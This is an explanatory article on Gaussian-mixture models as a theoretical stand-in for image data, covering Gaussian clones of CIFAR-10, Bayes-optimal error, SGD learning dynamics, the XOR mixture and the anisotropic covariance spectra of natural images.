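# Gaussian-mixture data as a model of image classification: what it captures and where it fails

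## What is Gaussian-mixture data, and why is it used in place of images?

Gaussian-mixture data are synthetic data used to study how machines learn to classify. Each class is a cloud of random points drawn from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, so the points are densest at the centre and thin out with distance. The classifier must tell from a point's position which cloud it came from. Theorists often use these clouds instead of photographs because they can calculate what a learning method will do on them, which is mostly impossible for photographs. Experiments are then needed to check whether the results also hold for photographs.

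### Images as points

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three (red, green and blue) for colour. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. An image classifier is a rule that assigns a class label to every point in that space. Training adjusts the rule to fit a set of points that people have already labelled.

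Four datasets appear often in this work. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, kept that size and format but made the task harder by replacing the digits with clothes, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. ImageNet is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in the full collection, but most experiments use the challenge subset, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

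Theory on images is hard because nobody can write down a formula for the distribution they come from, such as the population of dog photographs. Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024), in *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, describe a common workaround. One describes the population by its average, then by the average products of pairs of pixel values, then of triples and so on, and keeps only the first few terms. If one stops after the pairs, the natural model is a Gaussian.

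### The model and its variants

A Gaussian mixture produces a labelled point in two draws. First draw a class c, which comes up with probability p_c. Then draw the input x from the Gaussian that belongs to that class:

x | c ~ N(μ_c, K_c)

The class mean μ_c is the average input of class c. The class covariance K_c is a matrix that describes how much the inputs of the class vary around that mean, and in which directions. Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel, and the entry in row i and column j is positive when pixels i and j tend to be brighter than average together. To draw an input from class c, a program generates a vector v of independent standard Gaussian numbers and computes x = μ_c + K_c^(1/2) v. *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi, 2026) uses this method.

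Versions of the model differ mainly in what they allow K_c to be. In the simplest, K_c = σ²I for every class, where I is the identity matrix, so the clouds are isotropic, with variance σ² in every direction. A more realistic version gives all classes one shared anisotropic covariance K, so the clouds are ellipsoids, longer in some directions than others, with the same shape and orientation. The general version gives each class its own covariance. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, allow any set of covariances with some variance in every direction. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi allow directions with no variance but require the covariances to commute, so the ellipsoids share the same axes and differ only in their lengths along them.

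A class can also consist of several clouds. *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a mixture in which each point's hidden cluster determines its label, so two distant clusters may share a label. Real categories often have several clusters too. *ProtoSeam* (2026) describes a check on ImageNet that passed 150 random training images per class through a trained network and measured how far each landed from its class average. The check then fitted one and then two Gaussians to those distances. In 706 of the 1,000 classes, a second cluster appeared at a markedly different distance. Hard disks, for instance, split into internal and portable disks. The count is rough because the check used the network's internal features rather than pixels, and because it would miss two clusters at equal distance from the average.

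In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, one of cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses and the other of planes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. They then trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the real images, on a mixture of two Gaussians (one per group) and on a mixture of ten (one per original class). When tested on real images, both networks trained on mixtures at first kept pace with the one trained on real images, then fell behind after the same number of steps. By the end of training, the network trained on ten Gaussians did better than the one trained on two, so the extra clusters carried useful information.

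### Moments and cumulants

Moments describe a distribution order by order, so we can use them to say what a Gaussian leaves out. The moments of a random number x are the averages of its powers: m₁ = E[x], m₂ = E[x²], m₃ = E[x³] and so on. Suppose a pixel is white (value 1) in a tenth of the images of some class and black (value 0) in the rest. Since 1 and 0 do not change when raised to a power, every moment of this pixel is 0.1. Its variance is m₂ − m₁² = 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09.

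Now take a Gaussian with the same mean, 0.1, and the same variance, 0.09. Its third moment is not zero, because the mean and the variance alone already contribute to it: m₁³ + 3 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.028. The pixel's third moment is 0.1. The difference, 0.072, is what the pixel has at third order beyond anything its mean and variance imply, and this is its third cumulant:

κ₃ = m₃ − 3m₁m₂ + 2m₁³ = 0.1 − 0.03 + 0.002 = 0.072

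The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness (skewness), and is positive here because the pixel is usually dark and occasionally very bright. The fourth measures how heavy the tails are (kurtosis). Up to factorials, the cumulants are the coefficients in the expansion of the logarithm of E[exp(ξx)] in powers of ξ. For a Gaussian, this logarithm is quadratic in ξ, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero. Cumulants are therefore more convenient than moments for detecting departures from a Gaussian, because any nonzero cumulant of third or higher order indicates one.

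The covariance of CIFAR-10 images has about 4.7 million distinct entries, one for each pair of pixel values. The third cumulant has about 4.8 billion, one for each triple. Edges and textures, which involve many pixels at once, affect the third and higher cumulants.

### Gaussian clones

The variant closest to real images is the Gaussian clone, a synthetic dataset drawn from Gaussians fitted to the mean and covariance of each class in a real dataset. Refinetti and colleagues made two clones of CIFAR-10, using one Gaussian per class for each colour channel, centred on the real class mean. The simpler clone uses isotropic Gaussians with a single overall spread per class, while the other also matches the covariance of the real images. They then clipped pixel values to between 0 and 255, the range of a stored image.

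A Gaussian gives some probability to every value, including values no pixel can take. The black-and-white pixel above, replaced by its matching Gaussian, would come out darker than black in about 37% of draws. Clipping such values shifts the mean and variance a little and makes the samples slightly non-Gaussian. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with plain Gaussians, but also describes a version that needs no clipping. It uses gradient-based optimisation to find samples that have the right means and covariances, stay within the pixel range and are otherwise as random as possible. Without the range limit, the solution is the plain Gaussian, which has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance and so adds the least information beyond those two.

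The covariance is also hard to estimate, because it has 4.7 million distinct entries and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. Belrose and colleagues therefore used shrinkage, which blends the measured matrix with a simpler one to make the estimate more stable.

Belrose and colleagues generated range-limited samples that share only the means and covariances of the real classes. The fake MNIST digits are easy to recognise, but the fake CIFAR-10 images look nothing like airplanes, cats or ships. A classifier may still be able to classify images that a person can't recognise, because the samples keep whatever class information lies in average colours and in correlations between pairs of pixels.

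Refinetti and colleagues point out that the series cannot continue with a clone that matches the third cumulants of the real data and has zero for all higher ones. No such distribution exists, because either all cumulants beyond the second vanish or infinitely many do not. For closer approximations, they had to use images from generative neural networks, whose higher cumulants nobody sets directly.

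Other studies adapt the clone to their task. Loureiro and colleagues split MNIST into even and odd digits and Fashion-MNIST into clothes and accessories, then fitted one Gaussian to each group, so each Gaussian covers several of the original classes. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) studied networks that learn to remove noise from images, a task without labels, and fitted a single Gaussian to all of CIFAR-10.

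### The best possible error

A Gaussian mixture comes with something no photograph collection has, a known limit on how well any classifier can do. Take two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with means μ and −μ and the same isotropic covariance σ²I. The Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error, picks the class under which the observed x is more probable. The density of x in class y is proportional to exp(−‖x − yμ‖²/2σ²), so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

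(‖x + μ‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ² = 2 μ·x / σ²

The squared length of x cancels, so only the sign of μ·x matters. The best rule is to project x onto the line through the two means and classify it by which side of the midpoint it falls on.

The error follows in one more step. For a point of class +1, the projection μ·x is itself Gaussian, with mean ‖μ‖² and standard deviation σ‖μ‖. The rule errs when this number is negative, which happens with probability

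Φ(−‖μ‖/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. By symmetry the other class gives the same figure. If ‖μ‖/σ is 1, the lowest possible error is about 15.9%. At 2 it is 2.3%, and at 3 it is 0.13%.

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point lies about 55σ from its own class mean, because the small deviations in all the directions add up. But a classifier can still separate two classes whose means are only 6σ apart with an error of 0.13%, because nearly all of that scatter is perpendicular to the line between the means. The difficulty in high dimensions is finding that line from a limited number of examples.

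The same calculation gives different rules for other covariances. If the classes share an anisotropic K, the boundary is still flat but tilts to account for the noise. If each class has its own covariance, the squared terms no longer cancel, and Cohen and colleagues write the optimal rule as a quadratic function of x.

### Why theorists use it

One strong reason to use a Gaussian mixture in place of images is that its lowest possible error is known. When a network misclassifies 5% of a set of photographs, it is hard to tell how much of that error comes from poor training and how much from ambiguous pictures. With a Gaussian mixture, subtracting the lowest possible error from the network's error gives the part due to poor training.

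A Gaussian mixture also lets an experimenter change one property of the data at a time. Switching from images of cats and dogs to images of ships and trucks changes the means, the covariances and everything else at once, but in a mixture one can move the means further apart without changing the covariances, or the reverse. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) extends this control to higher-order statistics. In one dataset, the first class is a standard Gaussian and the second is non-Gaussian with adjustable cumulants. A companion dataset replaces the second class with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. A network trained on the non-Gaussian data is tested on both datasets, and any difference between its two scores comes from the higher-order cumulants.

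A Gaussian mixture can also supply unlimited data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so most people who train on it pass over them many times; Refinetti and colleagues did so 200 times. With a mixture, theorists can study one-pass SGD, the form of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the classifier after each example and never reuses one. This separates the effects of learning from those of memorising a fixed set. Unlimited data also makes small errors measurable, whereas with CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class, an error of 0.13% amounts to only one or two mistakes in each class.

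But the main attraction is mathematical. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the input values, and decides by its sign. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, so within class c the score follows N(w·μ_c, wᵀK_c w), whatever the thousands of weights in w may be. Two numbers per class fix the error. In the example with means ±μ and isotropic noise, the error of any w is

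Φ(−(‖μ‖/σ) cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and μ. A classifier that points 60 degrees away from the right direction, on data with ‖μ‖/σ = 2, makes 15.9% errors instead of 2.3%.

Training can then be described by two numbers, w·μ and the length of w, instead of the 3,072 coordinates of w. Each step of one-pass SGD changes w slightly, and the average effect of a step on the two numbers depends only on their current values, given ‖μ‖ and σ. When the dimension is large, the randomness of the individual examples averages out, and the two numbers follow a smooth curve predicted by equations for these average effects.

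Two numbers are not enough for anisotropic classes, because the weights grow at different speeds in directions of different variance. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi track the size of the weights, and their overlap with each class mean, along every axis of the covariances. They derive a closed system of differential equations for these quantities, which gives the exact loss at any time in training in the limit of high dimension. Loureiro and colleagues study only the end of training. For a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic loss, they derive equations whose solution gives the training and test errors of the fitted classifier.

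The Gaussian assumption may also be less restrictive than it looks. A sum over thousands of pixels can be nearly Gaussian even when the pixels are not. This is the intuition behind Gaussian universality, the property that a method's error depends on the data only through means and covariances. Where it holds, results calculated for the mixture also apply to the real data. Cohen and colleagues also mention that Gaussian mixtures can approximate any distribution, but this is true only if the number of clouds is unlimited, so it lends little support to a model with one cloud per class.

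### From irises to high dimensions

The idea is much older than image recognition by neural networks. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, took four measurements on each of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and looked for a weighted sum of the measurements that would tell species apart. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, said the resulting function separates chosen classes "better than any other linear function". This function is the linear discriminant, and its weights are the inverse of the within-class covariance multiplied by the difference of the class means. Fisher's original argument did not require Gaussian classes, but later statisticians added that assumption. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the discriminant is the Bayes-optimal rule.

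Fisher had 50 flowers per species and four measurements per flower, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 pixel values per image. With so few samples relative to the dimension, the textbook approach of estimating the covariance and then treating it as exact fails. Modern theory works in the proportional limit, where the number of samples n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, so the final formulas still account for estimation error. Loureiro and colleagues list the special cases that were solved before the general one: two classes with diagonal covariances, then two classes with a shared covariance, and several classes with diagonal covariances under the square loss. Their 2021 result covers any fixed number of classes, each with its own covariance. The 2026 equations of Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi also describe how the classifier changes during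 training, and they let the number of classes grow slowly (as the logarithm of d).

Comparisons with real images have to test whether an error or learning curve calculated for the mixture matches the one measured on images, and whether a classifier trained on images succeeds and fails for the same reasons as in the model. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because different mechanisms can produce the same error. For example, the error is 15.9% for the optimal classifier when ‖μ‖/σ is 1, and also for a classifier whose direction is 60 degrees from optimal when ‖μ‖/σ is 2.

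Matching learning curves bear on the first question. The second requires interventions, and Belrose and colleagues designed two. In one, they alter a picture of an airplane so that its class statistics (mean and covariance) become those of trucks, then check whether the network classifies it as a truck. In the other, they give the network synthetic samples that keep only the means and covariances of the real classes, then check whether it remains accurate.

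## How does the distance between class means affect learning?

For two classes with means μ and −μ, the lowest possible error is Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), which a classifier can achieve if μ is known. Learning μ from examples leads to a higher error, and the separation ‖μ‖/σ largely determines how many examples are needed. The effect is easiest to see with isotropic noise, because the classes then differ only in their means.

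### Estimating the means from examples

The simplest learner takes averages. Flip the sign of every example from class −1, so that all n examples scatter around μ, and average them:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + (σ/√n) z

Here z is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The learner then classifies a new point x by the sign of μ̂·x.

Averaging makes the noise in each coordinate √n times smaller, but there are d coordinates, and together they add about σ²d/n to the squared length of μ̂. Almost all of this noise is perpendicular to μ, so μ·μ̂ stays close to ‖μ‖². The angle θ between the estimated direction and the true one therefore satisfies

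cos θ = ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n)

A linear classifier at angle θ has error Φ(−(‖μ‖/σ) cos θ), so the error of the averaging classifier is approximately

Φ(−‖μ‖² / (σ√(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n)))

Take ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. With 100 examples, the noise adds about 31 to a squared length of 4. The estimated direction is then 70 degrees off and the error is about 25%. With 1,000 examples the angle falls to 41 degrees and the error to 6.6%. With 10,000 examples the error is 2.7%, close to the optimum of 2.3%. The same formula gives the errors for other separations:

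| Training examples | ‖μ‖/σ = 1 | ‖μ‖/σ = 2 | ‖μ‖/σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 6.6% | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 2.7% | 0.0037% |
| Unlimited | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.0032% |

The distance between class means affects the error more than the number of training examples does. When the noise term σ²d/n is much larger than ‖μ‖², the quantity inside Φ is about −(‖μ‖/σ)²√(n/d), so doubling the distance helps as much as collecting sixteen times as many examples.

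Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, derived this formula for ‖μ‖ = 1 and proved that no method can beat it in the proportional limit if every direction of μ is equally likely beforehand. So a deep network trained on the same 100 examples would have an expected error no lower than the 25% that averaging achieves.

With k equally common classes whose means are orthogonal and equally long, each class has only n/k examples, so the noise term becomes kσ²d/n. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) proves that averaging is still optimal in this case and beats a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Least squares multiplies the effective separation by √(1 − d/n), which reduces it by 17% with 10,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions. In effect, it also estimates the covariance and corrects for it, which adds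 error without benefit when the noise is isotropic.

Separation also determines whether labels are necessary. Lelarge and Miolane calculated the best possible error when only some of the points have labels. With as many points as dimensions, a learner can't infer anything about the classes from unlabelled points alone until ‖μ‖/σ exceeds 1. At much larger separations, a learner with no labels can split the points into two groups almost as accurately as a learner with every label, though it can't know which group is which class.

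### Learning by stochastic gradient descent

Logistic regression finds its weights w by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). One-pass SGD does this one fresh example at a time:

w ← w + (η/d) g y x, where g = 1/(1 + exp(y w·x))

Here η is the learning rate, and g is the probability that the current classifier assigns to the wrong class. Badly misclassified examples therefore change w most, and confidently correct ones hardly change it.

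The two numbers that describe the state of training are the overlap m = w·μ and the squared norm q = ‖w‖². They fix the distribution of y w·x for a fresh example, and the current error is Φ(−m/(σ√q)). One step changes m by (η/d) g (y x·μ). Since y x is μ plus noise, the average of this change has two parts:

- The mean contributes ‖μ‖² times the average of g.
- The noise contributes a negative amount, because g is smaller for examples whose noise happens to point along w. For Gaussian noise, integration by parts gives exactly −σ²m times the average of g(1 − g).

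The calculation for q is similar, but squaring the step adds (η/d)²g²‖x‖², and ‖x‖² is close to σ²d. If t is the number of examples divided by d, then for large d

dm/dt = η(‖μ‖²A − σ²mB)

dq/dt = 2η(mA − σ²qB) + η²σ²C

where A, B and C are the averages of g, g(1 − g) and g². All three depend only on m and q, so the equations need no further information. They are the isotropic case of the system that Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi derived. Over any fixed stretch of t, they proved, the gap between the real curve and the predicted one shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d.

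Two numbers are enough because isotropic noise has the same distribution in every direction. Only the directions of w and μ matter, and since ‖μ‖ is fixed, the length of w and its overlap with μ determine how the two vectors are placed relative to each other.

The last term, η²σ²C, comes from the randomness of single examples. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) showed that a term of this kind appears in many problems when the step size is of order 1/d. With smaller steps, the term vanishes and the weights follow the gradient of the average loss.

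SGD learns faster when the class means are farther apart. If training starts at w = 0, g is 1/2 for every example, and SGD just adds up the values of y x, which gives the averaging classifier. While the scores stay small, the error after n steps therefore follows the formula for n examples. SGD needs about dσ²/‖μ‖² examples to come within 45 degrees of the right direction. In 3,072 dimensions, that is 3,072 examples when ‖μ‖/σ is 1, 768 when it is 2 and 192 when it is 4.

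Setting both derivatives to zero shows where training ends. With a small learning rate, w settles near 2μ/σ², which gives the correct probability of each class at every point. It also keeps a random component perpendicular to μ, with a squared length of about η/2. This component causes excess error that persists unless the learning rate shrinks over time. The error is smaller when the means are far apart because the component of w along μ is longer. The loss never reaches zero because the clouds overlap. For σ = 1, Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi give a lower bound on the final loss of log(1 + exp(−c‖μ‖²)), where c is a constant.

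Large separation slows the last stage of training. Near the optimum, w converges at a rate of at most ησ²B. At that point, B falls from about 0.11 when ‖μ‖/σ is 1 to 0.017 when it is 2 and 0.001 when it is 3, because the classifier is already confident about nearly every example when the classes are far apart. The error on well-separated classes therefore levels off early, while the loss keeps falling slowly.

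### When separation grows with the dimension

A theorem about high dimensions needs an assumption about how the separation changes as the dimension d increases. If ‖μ‖/σ stays fixed, the lowest possible error also stays fixed, and a learner needs a number of examples n proportional to d. The problem remains nontrivial because the learner's error depends on n/d and on the method.

If the classes instead differ by the same small amount in every coordinate, ‖μ‖ grows as √d. When each coordinate of μ is a tenth of σ, ‖μ‖/σ is 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions, and the lowest possible error is about 1.5 in 100 million. The averaging classifier reaches an error of 0.004% with just 100 examples. In real images, each added pixel contributes less than this, because neighbouring pixels vary together and so carry some of the same information.

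With a fixed number of examples, the error of the averaging classifier goes to zero once ‖μ‖/σ grows faster than d^(1/4) (about 7.4 for d = 3,072), which is well below √d. Beyond that point, even finding the classes without labels becomes trivial. The squared distance between two points is about 2σ²d if they share a class and 4‖μ‖² more if they don't, with fluctuations of order σ²√d. Once ‖μ‖² is much larger than σ²√d, these distances are enough to sort the points into classes.

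Growing separation is still a common assumption. The model in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) includes the symmetric mixture of two Gaussians, and the paper's main theorem requires the total signal ‖μ‖² to grow in proportion to d. Separation also affects whether overfitting increases test error. When there are more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can fit the training labels perfectly. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gives conditions on the separation and the covariance under which such a classifier still approaches the optimal error as the dimension grows. Under stronger conditions, this holds even if some of the training labels are wrong.

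A real dataset has a single value of the dimension d, so we can't observe from it whether the distance between class means stays fixed or grows as d increases. The theorist chooses which to assume, and the sensible test of that choice is whether the resulting formula is accurate at the dataset's actual d and sample size n.

### The XOR mixture

Moving the clouds apart changes how many examples a learner needs when each class has one cloud. When each class has two, it can also change which learners succeed at all. In the XOR ("exclusive or") mixture, class +1 consists of clouds centred at μ and −μ, and class −1 of clouds centred at ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular and equally long. Both class means are zero, so there is no difference between them for the linear discriminant to use. No flat boundary can put more than three of the four clouds on the correct side.

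The optimal rule assigns each point to the nearest centre by comparing |μ·x| with |ν·x|. Its error is 2p(1 − p), where p = Φ(−‖μ‖/(√2σ)). When ‖μ‖/σ is 2, the error is 14.5%, compared with 2.3% for two clouds at μ and −μ, because neighbouring clouds are closer together here. A neural network can compute this rule exactly with four hidden neurons that output the positive parts of μ·x, −μ·x, ν·x and −ν·x, and an output layer that adds the first two and subtracts the others.

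In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) asked whether SGD finds such a solution, and whether simpler methods do as well. They trained both layers of networks with 4 to 10 hidden neurons by one-pass SGD on the squared error. They compared these networks with random features, a method that passes the input through P fixed random projections and a nonlinearity, then trains only a linear classifier on the results. As P grows, random features approach a kernel method, which classifies a new point by its similarity to the training points.

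With ‖μ‖ held at 1 and σ varied, the network came close to the optimal error across the whole range of separations. Its learning again follows a closed set of equations, now for the overlaps of each neuron with each centre and with the other neurons, plus the output weights. For four neurons there are 26 equations, and they predicted single training runs in 1,000 dimensions well. In a run with eight neurons, the weights first moved towards the four centres and then drifted slightly away, because the weights that minimise squared error differ slightly from those that make the fewest mistakes.

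Random features failed over much of the same range. In any random projection, the centre of a cloud contributes about √d times less than the noise. For shifts that small, the nonlinearity, averaged over the noise, is practically a straight line. The random features therefore transform the centres almost linearly and leave them in an XOR arrangement, which the linear classifier on top can't separate.

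The separation at which random features begin to work depends on the number of examples n and the number of features P. Refinetti and colleagues found that they beat guessing only when ‖μ‖/σ is large compared with

√d / min(n, P)^(1/4)

If n is proportional to d, this threshold grows as d^(1/4), so at any fixed separation random features and kernels fall to chance accuracy as the dimension increases. To succeed at a fixed separation, they need on the order of d² examples, whereas the network needs on the order of d. For d = 3,072 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 3.7, up to a constant factor. At that separation, the optimal rule already misclassifies fewer than 1% of examples.

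Simulations with ten hidden neurons and σ² = 0.05 showed the effect of scaling:

- With the distances between centres fixed, the network's error did not depend on the dimension, while random features approached random guessing.
- With distances growing as √d, both methods approached zero error. The problem that had separated them became trivial.
- When the clouds were far apart in one direction but close in the other, random features did better than guessing, but their error stopped improving with dimension and stayed above the network's.

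The original calculation was not fully rigorous, but later proofs support the claim about sample sizes. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 and whose label depends on the product of two of them. She proved that ordinary minibatch SGD learns this rule from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) extends the result to Gaussian inputs that don't form separate clouds, so many points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

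*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies data with K clusters, rather than four, in 2K dimensions. Each cluster has its own rule for predicting the label. The cluster means have length 1, and the clusters need not be well separated. When the network starts with small weights, individual neurons come to specialise in single clusters. As the number of clusters grows, the network needs fewer examples than either standard kernel methods or a kernel method that learns a linear transformation of its inputs, because neither can compute separate features for each cluster.

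### When training gets stuck

Training doesn't always reach the optimal classifier, even when the network can represent it. Ben Arous and colleagues studied the XOR mixture with the logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights. With four hidden neurons, training from a random start reached the optimal classifier with probability only 3/32, or about 9%. From the other starts, it settled on a classifier with substantial error.

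The network can recognise a cloud only if at least one neuron ends up there. The sign of a neuron's output weight determines which class it supports, and the sign of its initial overlap with the centres determines which of that class's two clouds it moves towards. Each neuron is therefore equally likely to end up at any of the four clouds, so four neurons cover all four with probability 4!/4⁴ = 3/32.

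In this problem, extra neurons help by making a good start more likely. By the same reasoning, the chance of success is 62% with eight neurons, 78% with ten and 99% with twenty. Refinetti and colleagues had observed the same pattern in simulations, where wider networks reached the good solution more often, but their error was no lower when they did.

A similar failure happens even with one cloud per class, where logistic regression would be enough. Ben Arous and colleagues found that a network with two hidden neurons reached the optimum from only half of random starts. In the other half, both output weights had the same sign, so the network assigned every point to one class and got half of them wrong.

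These probabilities come from a limit in which the dimension goes to infinity first and the separation afterwards. In 500 simulated runs with 500 dimensions and a finite separation, the observed fractions were close to the predictions. The bad solutions are unstable, so noise can eventually move the network away from them, but this takes far longer than the initial learning.

### Other kinds of noise, and repeated use of the data

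Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, proved that the equations for one-pass SGD with Gaussian noise also hold for any noise with independent coordinates, the same mean and variance, and enough finite moments. The class means and starting weights must also be spread over many coordinates, so that each score is a sum of many small independent contributions and therefore nearly Gaussian. The result covers two-layer networks on the XOR mixture, but it fails in some problems if the starting weights are concentrated on a few coordinates. It also does not extend to the small random fluctuations around the predicted curve, which affect how training leaves an unstable solution. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixels are far from independent.

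Most training on images also breaks the one-pass assumption by reusing examples. The weights then come to depend on the noise in those particular examples, so the overlap and norm no longer determine the distribution of the training scores. Physicists handle this with dynamical mean-field theory, whose equations track how each step depends on all earlier ones. The equations often match experiments, but many of them lacked a proof.

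*A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* derives mean-field equations for a broad family of algorithms that use the whole training set at every step, including gradient descent with momentum. The theorem compares training with a substitute process that replaces the data matrix, which training reuses at every step, with fresh Gaussian vectors and terms that account for the effect of earlier steps. For any finite number of examples and dimensions, the substitute has exactly the same probability distribution as a slightly perturbed version of the original training. As the numbers of examples and dimensions grow at a fixed ratio, the perturbation vanishes and the mean-field equations follow. The proof assumes that the number of training steps is fixed, that updates respond smoothly to their inputs, and that the quantities in the equations converge.

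The worked example is a single neuron trained on classes with identity covariance. The class means enter the equations only through their inner products with each other and with the starting weights. The one-pass result that only the relative positions of the means matter therefore extends to repeated data, though one now needs a whole history of overlaps instead of two current values. For two means of length 1 with inner product v, the distance between them is √(2 − 2v), so changing v from 0 to −0.5 increases it from 1.41 to 1.73.

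The same paper proposes a way to remove the perturbation at finite sizes, but does not prove that it works. With 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the correction came close to the measured variation between runs for a smooth activation function, but was inaccurate for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The theory may also fail if the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of examples, as it does when SGD goes through a dataset one example at a time.

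## How does the shape of the noise around each mean affect learning?

When the noise is isotropic, the best linear classifier points along the line between the class means. When some directions are noisier than others, the best classifier turns away from that line and relies more on the less noisy directions. Gradient descent starts along the line between the means and corrects for the noise only later in training.

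### The linear discriminant

Take two equally likely classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance K. Multiplying every input by K^(−1/2) turns this into the isotropic problem. It divides each axis of the ellipsoids by the standard deviation along that axis, so both clouds become isotropic with variance 1, and their means move to ±K^(−1/2)μ. In the new coordinates, the best rule projects onto the line through the means, which amounts to computing

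(K^(−1/2)μ)·(K^(−1/2)x) = (K⁻¹μ)·x

So in the original coordinates the best weights are w = K⁻¹μ, which is Fisher's linear discriminant. The lowest possible error follows from the length of the new mean:

Φ(−√(μᵀK⁻¹μ))

For K = σ²I, this is Φ(−‖μ‖/σ). In general, if λ_ρ is the variance along the ρ-th axis of the ellipsoids and μ_ρ is the component of μ along that axis, then μᵀK⁻¹μ = Σ_ρ μ_ρ²/λ_ρ. A direction in which the means barely differ can still contribute a lot to this sum if its variance is small enough.

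A two-dimensional example shows how much the shape of the noise matters. Let μ = (1, 0.5) and K = diag(4, 0.25), so the noise has standard deviation 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The error of any linear classifier w is Φ(−w·μ/√(wᵀKw)).

| Rule | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 30.9% |
| Along μ | (1, 0.5) | 26.8% |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 15.9% |
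| Linear discriminant, K⁻¹μ | (0.25, 2) | 13.2% |

A classifier that ignores the first coordinate does much better than one that projects the data onto the line between the means, even though the means differ twice as much in the first coordinate as in the second. The linear discriminant points 56 degrees away from μ.

Anisotropy can make a problem easier or harder, depending on where μ points. With K and the length of μ fixed, the lowest possible error is 28.8% when μ points along the noisy axis and 1.3% when it points along the quiet axis. Isotropic noise with the same total variance gives about 22% whichever way μ points.

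### Why image covariances are anisotropic

Neighbouring pixels vary together. Suppose two neighbours each have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The variance is 1.95 in the direction where both brighten together and 0.05 in the direction where one brightens as the other darkens, a ratio of 39. Over a whole image, broad patterns of light and dark therefore vary much more than fine contrasts between neighbours.

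The anisotropy appears in the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the axes of its ellipsoid. For both CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and patches of ImageNet photographs, these eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law of their rank, with no clear gap between a few large ones and a bulk of small ones. The variances of single pixels don't show the anisotropy, because they are comparable across the whole image in both datasets, as *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) describes.

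*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) found that the power law starts at about the tenth eigenvalue and continues for a few orders of magnitude. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, extended this to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and Tiny ImageNet. In all five, the eigenvalue of rank i fell as i^(−1−a), with a between 0 and 1/2. For Fashion-MNIST, a was about 1/4. When they added increasing amounts of independent noise to the Fashion-MNIST images, the spectrum flattened until the power law disappeared, as expected if the power law comes from correlations between pixels. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) connects these spectra to Ruderman's earlier claim that natural images follow power-law scaling.

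In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) measured an exponent of −1.35 for CIFAR-10 over ranks 11 to 200. On that fit, the variance falls about 50-fold from the 11th direction to the 200th. The fitted exponent is −1.29 over ranks 1 to 100, so it depends slightly on which ranks are included.

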